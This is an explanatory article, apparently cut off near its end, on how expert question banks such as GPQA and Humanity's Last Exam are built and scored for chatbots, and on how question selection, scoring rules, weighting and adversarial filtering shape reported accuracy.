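# Grading a general-purpose chatbot on expert question sets: how question selection and scoring rules shape the reported accuracy

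## What a fixed bank of expert questions is and how a score comes out of it

A question bank is a fixed set of questions with stored correct answers. A tester puts the questions to every model in the same form, and researchers call this kind of test a benchmark. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) gives a benchmark three parts: a dataset, one or more metrics, and a way to combine the results. The models tested are the large language models behind general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from huge amounts of text and can reply to questions on almost any subject. The questions in an expert bank normally take specialist training to answer, in fields such as medicine, law, physics and philosophy.

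The result is usually a single number, the accuracy, which is the share of all questions in the bank that the model answered correctly, with unanswered questions counted as not correct. Developers quote accuracies when they release a model, and outside testers publish league tables of them. A figure such as 50% depends on many decisions, which are easiest to see by following a single question through the process.

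### One question, from its writing to its mark

Suppose a structural engineer writes this question for a bank: "A uniform beam 6 metres long, supported at both ends, carries a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre along its whole length. What is the greatest bending moment in the beam, and where does it occur?" (The bending moment measures how strongly the load bends the beam at a given point.) She adds a short derivation and her answer, which is 30 kilonewton-metres at the two ends.

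A second engineer works the problem without looking at her answer and gets 45 kilonewton-metres in the middle. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different supports. He assumed a beam resting on its supports, where the greatest moment is the load per metre times the length squared, divided by 8. She assumed a beam with its ends built rigidly into walls, where the divisor is 12 and the greatest moment is at the walls. She rewrites the question to mention the walls, they agree on 30, and the question goes into the bank. Without the second engineer, every model that read the question his way would have been marked wrong.

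Her stored answer becomes one line of the answer key, the set of answers that the tester marks replies against. Not every bank's questions are written by people. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources for the bank of the same name, which belongs to the testing company Artificial Analysis. "Expert" there describes how hard the questions are, not who wrote them.

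Organisers may still leave a sound question out of the bank. Some use adversarial selection, which means they write or keep questions because one or more models answered them wrongly. A model whose wrong answers decide which questions enter the bank is called a filter model. If the filter model correctly answers 30 to the beam question, the organisers leave the question out, however good it is. Other organisers might want a representative sample, in which the mix of questions matches a stated kind of real use, such as everything that practising engineers ask a chatbot in a month. Others collect trick questions, which are easy to answer once understood but are worded or altered so that a habitual answer is wrong.

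To run the test, a program sends the model a prompt, which consists of the question and the tester's instructions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes the AA-Omniscience prompt with a question from the bank, which asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The testers ask for only the answer and tell the model to admit when it does not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Instructions like these encourage abstentions, which are replies in which the model declines to answer.

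Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) built Humanity's Last Exam, a bank of 2,500 questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they have the model write out its reasoning, then give a final answer and state its confidence from 0% to 100%. They use the confidence figures to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets about half of the questions right when it states 50% confidence.

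A grader, which may be a person, a program or a language model, then decides whether the reply matches the answer key. A program that looks for identical text would reject "30 kN·m, at the walls", because the key has "kilonewton-metres" and "the two ends". Many testers therefore use a second language model as the grader. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini and let it accept equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal.

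Jackson and colleagues have their grader give each answer one of four labels. On the beam question, "30 kN·m, at the walls" is correct, and "30 kN·m" with no location is partly correct. "45 kN·m, in the middle" is incorrect, and "I can't say without knowing the beam's cross-section" counts as not attempted. Some testers give partial credit, a mark between zero and full, when an answer is imprecise, partly right or incomplete, like the one with no location. A one-line key is no use for long answers, so testers score each one with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that each have their own marks.

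### The same 100 replies, several scores

The last step is to apply a scoring rule, which turns the marks into a number. For example, on a bank of 100 questions, a model might give 50 correct replies, 10 partly correct replies, and 25 wrong replies, and abstain on the other 15. Every row of this table uses the same model and the same replies.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
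| Accuracy (fully correct, out of all questions) | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Accuracy with half a mark for partly correct replies | (50 + 5) ÷ 100 | 55% |
| Fully correct, out of attempted questions | 50 ÷ 85 | 59% |
| One mark for each correct reply, minus one for each error | 50 − 25 | +25 |
| Wrong replies, out of questions not answered fully correctly | 25 ÷ 50 | 50% |

The +25 is not a percentage. It lies on a scale from −100 to +100, and it comes from an error penalty: marks taken away for a wrong answer, so that it scores below an abstention. Jackson and colleagues use exactly this rule for what they call the Omniscience Index. They call the quantity in the bottom row the hallucination rate, and that name needs care. A hallucination rate of 50% sounds as if half of everything the model said were false, when in this example 25 replies out of 100 were. (Three more terms belong to the same family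 of choices. The confidence threshold concerns when a model should answer at all under an error penalty, while pass@k and pass^k concern repeated attempts at the same question.)

The scoring rule can change which model ranks first. In the results Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36%, but it gave fewer wrong answers and came first on the Omniscience Index with 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking now counts accuracy and hallucination rate on this bank separately, with twice the weight on accuracy.

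The settings used to run a model also affect its score. The top three entries on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a live leaderboard, are all Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. It scores 74.3% at the maximum setting, 68.9% one step down, and 66.2% at the step below that. Small changes in how questions are presented can also matter. Gevers and colleagues cite an experiment in which minor alterations to MMLU, a well-known exam, moved models up or down by as many as eight places in the ranking.

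A reported accuracy depends on the questions, the grader, the scoring rule and the run settings as well as the model, so a statement like "Model X scores 74%" is incomplete without those details.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, wants the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders used for every model in a comparison. In its *Best Practice* (2026), it allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about its ability. Either way, it wants testers to record the model version, provider, prompt and settings. Readers need these details alongside each score to tell whether two scores are comparable.

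### Saturation, and the move to harder questions

MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a broad multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. It was once hard for language models, but Phan and colleagues say they built a harder test because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. When one model scores 91% and another 92%, the results are little help in judging which is better.

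A test is usually called saturated when scores are so near the top that it can no longer separate the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The leading models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the leading models all score about, say, 30%, only the first condition holds, and the paper calls this stagnation. Such a test may still separate better models in the future.

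To find out how common the problem is, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best score with the fifth best on each of 60 text benchmarks. They divide the gap by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that gap, to get R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On a bank of 10,000 questions with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90%, the index is about 0.78, inside the band they label high, which starts at 0.7. If the fifth-best score is 80% instead, the index is about 0.002.

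By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that count is rough. To stop a few very large test sets from dominating the results, the formula uses the square root of each test's size, so it treats a bank of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. An ordinary calculation on all 10,000 would put the standard error of that two-point gap at about 0.4 points, and the two models would look clearly different. When the researchers reran the index with full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. The results support the conclusion that many widely used tests no longer separate the best models well, but not the more precise claim that 48% are saturated.

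Larger banks and banks curated by experts held up better in the study. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but this finding is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

A test is saturated when models reach its ceiling. If the test is valid, those models may have mastered what it covers, and a user who needs only that can pick any of them. But saturation makes models harder to compare, so test makers have written harder expert sets, including GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and later Humanity's Last Exam.

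Models have quickly improved on the harder sets. Phan and colleagues report that models available before the release of Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7% and 8.5% on it, and that GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. The 74.3% on the current leaderboard comes from a different tester, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but scores have clearly risen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the gain at 30 percentage points in a single year and notes that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate in months. The tests in Artificial Analysis' overall index have changed quickly too. In late 2025 the index included GPQA's hardest questions, a tougher version of MMLU, and Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis has since dropped the first two and replaced the third with a revised 1,000-question selection.

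### Three things people use a score for

People use accuracy scores to support different claims, such as that model A is better than model B. To support that claim, the tester has to mark both models the same way, and the gap has to be larger than chance would produce. It also matters which questions the claim covers. In *New Report* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the bank) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the bank is only one possible sample from that population. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on similar questions in general.

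Another claim is that models are better than they were a year ago. To test it, the bank, the grader and the scoring rule must stay the same while the models change, and scores must not reach the bank's ceiling before the comparison ends. Newer models may also have seen the questions. Phan and colleagues list models released after their bank became public separately in their results, because the builders of those models had access to it. Some of a rise in scores may come from that access, but it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

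The most ambitious claim, a prediction of how often users will get wrong answers, needs a representative sample of what users ask. Even on the bank itself, an accuracy of 50% does not mean that half of a chatbot's replies are wrong. In the table above, 25 were wrong. Users also ask a very different mix of questions. Few ask about bending moments in a built-in beam, and a model that fails half of a set chosen for its difficulty may do far better on what they do ask. NIST's generalized accuracy does not account for this difference, since it covers only questions similar to those in the bank.

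A high score can also mislead. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not alone suggest an ability to do independent research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index.

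## Choosing the questions: subjects, weights and expert checks

A score can support a claim about what engineers, doctors or ordinary users will get from a chatbot only if the tester chose the questions with that claim in mind. Most of the choosing happens before the tester runs any models. The tester writes down what the score should represent, lists the subjects and their shares of the question set, recruits writers, and has other experts answer the questions without seeing the answer key. If those experts dispute a question, the writer fixes it or the tester discards it.

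### From a claim to a list of subjects

"This model correctly answers the questions that structural engineers look up at work" is a claim specific enough to build a test on. It excludes exam puzzles and the history of bridge design, and an outsider could use it to judge whether a given question belongs. "This model knows engineering" is too vague, because two engineers could write completely different question sets for it. Questions can also be chosen by criteria other than frequency of use. AA-Omniscience, for example, selects topics for their economic importance.

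The tester then decides how many questions each subject gets and lists the numbers in a table, which exam boards call a blueprint. For the structural engineers, a 200-question blueprint might have 60 questions on beams and frames, 50 on foundations, 50 on building codes and 40 on materials. The question about the built-in beam would be one of the 60 on beams and frames. Without a blueprint, a question bank tends to fill up with the favourite subjects of whoever writes the most questions.

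A blueprint can have more than one dimension. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the foundations of early reading in English and Kiswahili, places every question on a fixed grid of language areas, such as phonics and syntax, against school grades. Other blueprints divide questions by the kind of thinking involved. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) describes a bank divided equally among four levels: remembering, understanding, applying and analysing. Testers can also borrow a blueprint, as researchers did for *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) when they checked their questions against the official specifications of standardised exams, including the skill each question should test.

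Content validity is how well a test covers its subject. According to *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), experts usually judge it by reading the questions, whereas other kinds of validity often rely on statistics. They look for missing topics and for questions that don't belong. They can do much of this from the blueprint alone, when a gap is still easy to fix.

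### How much the weights matter

Suppose a model gets 60% of mathematics questions right and 30% in each of seven other fields. If mathematics makes up 41% of the bank, its accuracy is 0.41 × 60 + 0.59 × 30, or 42.3%. If all eight fields count equally, it is (60 + 7 × 30) ÷ 8, or 33.8%. A second model that gets 40% in every field scores 40% under both weightings, so it ranks below the first model when mathematics makes up 41% of the bank and above it when the fields count equally. Neither weighting is wrong in itself, but a buyer who has little use for mathematics would be better served by the second model. Humanity's Last Exam also leans heavily towards mathematics.

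Published results show the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It compared o1 with the earlier GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The last row of this table is an average that gives the three fields equal weight.

| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
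| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Published score | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Score with equal weights | 53.8% | 75.6% |

The published overall scores match the scores by field only if about 10% of the questions are biology, 47% chemistry and 43% physics. If the three fields had equal weight, the gap between the models would shrink from 26.7 points to 21.8.

With equal weights, however, about 19 biology questions would determine a third of the score, so a single biology answer would move the total by almost 1.8 points, compared with 0.5 points in the published version. A tester who wants biology to count for a third should get more biology questions written, because giving more weight to the few that exist also increases the effect of chance on the score.

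Weights matter less for ranking a large and varied group of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) examined the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. About 78% of the questions lie outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), so someone who picks an engineering assistant by its MMLU total is relying mostly on non-STEM questions. Of the 50 models with the best totals, 46 were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 39 were on the STEM questions.

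This is less serious for the engineer than it looks, because much of it comes from the smaller number of STEM questions, which makes the STEM ranking noisier. When Paquin and Jain ranked the models on random sets of questions of the same size, about 7 of the top 50 dropped out, compared with 11 on STEM, and the difference could be chance. They also estimated the correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability at 0.965, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. Models tuned for reasoning departed most from this pattern and did better on STEM than their totals suggested, so a buyer choosing between them has the most to lose by looking only at the total.

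The simplest remedy is to publish a score for each subject next to the total. Readers can then apply their own weights.

### GPQA: selection by human performance

A tester who has a blueprint still needs good questions. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), by David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to select questions by how people perform on them. "Google-proof" means that a clever person from another field can't find the answer by searching the web.

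People who held or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. A second expert in the same field answered each question blind and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. Another expert answered the revised version. Finally, three non-experts with comparable training in other fields tried the question with unrestricted web access.

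Writing and checking the questions cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the researcher who ran the project. That is roughly $600 for each of the 198 questions in the Diamond set. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The rough budget for each question was two hours of work: 30 minutes for the writer, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts. The non-experts took longer than budgeted, partly because the organisers offered large bonuses for correct answers. Recruiting experts was also difficult, since they usually have good jobs already.

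Across all the questions collected, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the cases where they chose something else, they later recognised their mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, which testers can use as a rough ceiling on meaningful scores. The non-experts, who could use the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, scored 34%, only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

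The main version of GPQA has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the Diamond subset as those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. The organisers also included questions that only one expert answered correctly if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

Two blind experts are a good but imperfect check. If a question is so flawed that both can only guess among the four options, they will still both pick the writer's answer one time in 16. Experts can also miss an error in the wording. One GPQA physics question, on quantum computing, attributes a mathematical object called a Kraus operator to a state, when it belongs to a process that acts on states. The first validator got the question wrong, put this down to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and praised the question. The second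 pointed out the faulty wording, but the procedure allowed revision only after the first check, so the error stayed in. A tester with the budget should allow another revision after the last expert has answered, and then have someone new check the revised version.

### The human baseline and the latest scores

Readers often compare model scores on Diamond with the wrong human figures. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the experts' 65% and the non-experts' 34% next to the 198 Diamond questions, but both figures come from the larger collection. The validators' results on Diamond itself would not be a fair baseline either. Questions were included because experts answered them correctly and non-experts did not, which raises the experts' accuracy on the set and lowers the non-experts'.

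A fair comparison between a model and human experts needs experts whose answers were not used to select the questions. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and found that o1 outscored them. The company added that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and models have since come close to the top of the scale. On the current leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, two questions ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a separate leaderboard, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45% on September 1, 2026, about half a question ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Scores can differ by a fraction of a question when a tester averages several runs.) Vals AI no longer runs the test on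 new models because scores have saturated.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

The GPQA procedure would exclude the beam question from the previous section as not Google-proof, because a physicist from another specialty could find the formula for a built-in beam in a few minutes. Practising engineers still need the answer. Selecting questions by how hard people find them removes much of a profession's ordinary knowledge. It favours questions that outsiders cannot look up, including obscure facts and problems written in specialist notation, as well as problems that need a lot of reasoning.

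From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* goes further, arguing that GPQA measures how well a model retrieves specialist information, because the organisers chose questions that defeated intelligent outsiders, and that people are wrong to cite it as evidence of reasoning. This is partly right, since a non-expert can reason well and still lack a fact. But o1's results don't fit a test of retrieval alone. OpenAI presented its comparison of o1 with GPT-4o as a measure of improved reasoning, and o1 led by 33 points in physics, 24 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. Most likely, the physics questions depend heavily on reasoning and the biology questions more on knowledge, a difference that a single score for all three subjects hides.

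How hard a question is for people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for a model. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French quiz questions labeled by difficulty. Average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones, so the labels partly predicted how well models did. The researchers then gave five French speakers questions from the six topics where models scored highest and the six where they scored lowest. The people did gradually worse as the questions got harder, while on unfamiliar topics the models stayed close to random guessing even at the beginner level. Five people is a small sample, but the pattern would make sense if models struggle mainly because their training data contained little text about a topic.

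In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which none of the three human judgments was correct. The researchers reviewed these cases and found no single cause.

Human performance is therefore good evidence that a question is answerable and that its answer key is correct, but much weaker evidence of how well a model will do. Anyone who needs questions that are hard for models has to test them on models, which creates other problems.

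### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users don't care much about a model's score on any particular mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether the model can do mathematics, and researchers often report the benchmark score as if it were a measure of that general ability.

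*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how test builders deal with this. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, all published by the end of 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness, that have several possible meanings or no clear one. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

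The sampling was often weak too. About 12% of the benchmarks took their questions only from easily available datasets, and another 27% did so in part. Only 17% drew any questions at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, which suits the competition, but a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will handle awkward numbers.

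These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper. Its main finding, that nearly every benchmark had at least one weakness, does not depend on the exact figures.

A question set can cover less than its name suggests. Gevers and colleagues cite an analysis of MMLU in which 85% of the questions testing geographic knowledge were about North America or Europe. A good score on those questions is poor evidence that a model can answer geography questions from users in Nigeria or Indonesia.

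In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on each. Many benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, and many also required other abilities. Both faults make a score hard to interpret. If a reasoning test requires rare facts, for example, a wrong answer could come from bad reasoning or from missing knowledge. A tester can run the same kind of check on a draft question set and fill the gaps before publishing it.

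Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can correlate closely even if the tests measure different skills. A high correlation with an established test may therefore not validate a new one. When Kearns applied a standard statistical method for finding the abilities behind many benchmark scores, the dominant factor appeared to be little more than a stand-in for model size. The high correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability on MMLU may also reflect model size rather than a shared skill.

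### Why the answers are short, and what that leaves out

Even with a careful blueprint, most testers accept only questions with a short answer that anyone can check. Short answers are easy to mark and leave less room for dispute about whether a reply is correct. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching against the key for at least some of their marking, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

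Multiple choice is the most convenient format, but it changes the question. If the beam question offered "30, at the walls" and "45, in the middle" as options, they would alert the model that the answer depends on the supports, which is the one thing the second engineer missed. Zhou and colleagues note that testers can also make a question easier or harder by removing or adding options, without changing the knowledge and reasoning it requires.

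Short-answer questions also exclude a lot of what experts do. A structural engineer spends time asking clients for missing information, choosing between several acceptable designs, marking up drawings and writing reports that other people have to act on. None of this work can be graded against a one-line answer key, so adding more short-answer questions to the bank doesn't help to cover it.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual recipe of text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can do in a few hours is obsolete, and gives GPQA as the typical example. It suggests, among other things, using settings where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews and writing contests. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad set a precedent when its official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs.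 Epoch AI still considers short reasoning questions useful because they can help show whether faulty reasoning caused a model to fail at a longer task.

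## Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

To build a question set that models find hard, organisers test draft questions on existing models and keep the ones those models get wrong.

One way to keep only the questions that models get wrong is to filter an existing pool. The organisers give every question to a filter model and discard the ones it answers correctly. The other way is model-in-the-loop writing, in which the writer drafts a question, sees the model's answer within seconds, and revises until the model fails. If a model solves a question about a loaded beam, for example, a filter drops it, whereas a writer might make the load uneven, or let one support sink by a centimetre, and try again. This produces a new question that targets something the model does badly.

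The case for both methods is strong. On a saturated question set, experts have spent hours checking questions that no longer separate the models. Humanity's Last Exam logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that would defeat the models, and about 57,000 failed and never reached a human reviewer. Reviewing those once would have taken around 14,000 hours at 15 minutes each, the time GPQA allowed for one expert validation. The true saving is smaller, since some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. OpenAI has also used models' failures to select questions. Writers collected the factual questions in SimpleQA against GPT-4, and HealthBench Hard consists of health conversations that models handled badly.

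The difficulty is in interpreting the scores afterwards.

### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam. They offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. A question that the models could answer won nothing, so contributors had good reason to look for obscure material. One accepted question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports.

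*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) filtered its text questions with six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Questions with an image, about 14% of the final set, went only to the first four because o1-mini and o1-preview could not process images. GPT-4o also graded the answers at this stage.

A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be luck. Without this allowance, the organisers would have lost many good questions, because if six models guess independently among five options, all six are wrong only 26% of the time, while at most one is right 66% of the time. The exam combined this filter with model-in-the-loop writing, in which the organisers encouraged writers to change a question, for example by adding answer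 options, when a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts logged | over 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated the models | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 |
| Public questions after final approval | 2,700 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each surviving question one to three reviews and helped the writer improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the best questions and kept some as a private set. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains the last cut, from 2,700 questions to 2,500. The organisers removed questions with errors that the public had reported and questions that were easy to look up, then replaced some of them from a backup pool.

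The organisers again used models to find questions that were easy to look up. They flagged a question if a model with web search answered it correctly and a model without search did not. Staff then checked each flagged question by hand. This is another adversarial filter, aimed at models with search tools, but applying it hardly changed the scores.

A filter also lets in questions whose stored answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail.

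### The launch scores and what came after

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* calls the low launch scores, 2.7% to 8.5%, "partially by design", since the organisers had tried to remove every question that models could answer. It also warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, so a model that guessed on all of them and got everything else wrong could score up to 4.8% on average. A rise from 3% to 5% might therefore come only from better luck or a greater willingness to guess.

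Larger rises followed. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly early. In August 2025, the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was GPT-5's 25.3%. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record on 12 February 2026, with 48.4%. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, based on Anthropic's own tests. The 74.3% mentioned earlier, from Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, is the score of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

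These figures come from different testers under different conditions, and the conditions can change a score by several points. Web search and other tools raised Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5% in R&D World's table, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2%. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that other leaderboards often leave out models with tools and mix results on the full exam with results on its text-only questions. Search may also let a model find the published answers. To deal with this, according to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the testers of Claude Mythos Preview blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a source.

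Refusals also complicate the reported accuracy. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but safety classifiers stop it from answering some prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% while refusing 9% of the exam. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* later listed it at 55.5%, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

None of this comes close to explaining a rise from under 10% to well over 50%, so models have become far better at these questions. It is harder to say how the models tested at launch compared with one another, or how much of the apparent difficulty came from the filter.

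### A second try at the same questions

Suppose an organiser has a pool of 1,000 questions. The filter model has a 95% chance of answering 600 of them correctly, a 50% chance on 300, and a 5% chance on the other 100. Its expected accuracy on the pool is (570 + 150 + 5) ÷ 1,000, or 72.5%. The organiser asks the model each question once and keeps only those it gets wrong.

| Chance of a correct answer | Questions in the pool | Failed once and kept | Correct on a second try |
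|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 28.5 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 108.25 |

The filter model scored 0% on the 275 kept questions because the organiser kept only questions it got wrong. When the organiser asks them again, the same model gets about 108 right, or 39%. It had at least an even chance of answering 180 of them correctly and was unlucky the first time. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which anything selected for an extreme result tends to give a less extreme one next time. If a company rereleased the model under a new name, it would seem to have improved from 0% to 39%.

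Now take a rival that is equally able, with the same spread of chances over the 1,000 questions. If it finds the same questions hard, it also scores 39% on the kept set. If its weak spots have nothing to do with the filter model's, the 275 questions are an ordinary sample as far as it is concerned, and it scores its usual 72.5%. Most real rivals would probably land somewhere in between, because models share many errors but not all of them. (In principle the rival could do even better. If it were strongest exactly where the filter model was weakest, it would score 91%.)

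The effect on rankings is clearer with a third model, a hypothetical successor to the filter model. The same questions are hard for it, but it does better on all of them: its chances of answering correctly are 99%, 80% and 30%.

| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 275 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter model, second try | 72.5% | 39.4% |
| Improved successor | 86.4% | 64.8% |
| Rival with unrelated errors | 72.5% | 72.5% |

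Filtering widens the gap between the filter model and its successor from 14 points to 25, as the organiser intended. But it also ranks the rival first, although the successor scores 14 points higher on the full pool. A filtered set can therefore be useful for tracking one family of models but misleading for comparing families.

Humanity's Last Exam used a much stricter filter than this, keeping a question only if every model tested on it, up to six, got it wrong. Its launch results allow a rough check for the same effects. Phan and colleagues list three more models than the later journal article does.

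| Model | Filter model? | Launch score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% (text questions only) |

The filter models scored above zero on questions they had previously gotten wrong, which Phan and colleagues attribute to randomness in how models answer. The effect was small, presumably because most of the questions were far too hard for these models. Filtering did not clearly lower the filter models' scores relative to other models, since Grok 2, which was not used as a filter, scored lower than three of the four that were. The comparison that most suggests it did is between two OpenAI models, o1, which was used as a filter, and o3-mini, which was not. On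 text questions alone, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini 13.4%, with most of the difference coming from mathematics. Either o3-mini was better at these questions, or the filter had removed questions that o1 would usually get right. Only a test on an unfiltered sample could distinguish these explanations.

For the models used to filter the questions, the launch scores came from a second attempt. Those scores already reflected regression to the mean, so it can't explain the later rise.

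### What Phang and colleagues found

The main experimental evidence on filtering comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, a filtering algorithm that other researchers had developed, and adapted it so that the test questions never influenced the filter itself. Their version works like this:

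1. Train the filter model briefly on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Split the training questions at random, many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the answers to the other part and to all the test questions.
3. Give each question a score, which is the share of classifiers that predicted its answer correctly.
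4. Remove every test question whose score reaches a set threshold, along with the most predictable training questions.
5. Repeat with the remaining questions until too few of the training questions are predictable.

Many classifiers vote on each question, so an easy question isn't kept just because one classifier happens to get it wrong. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

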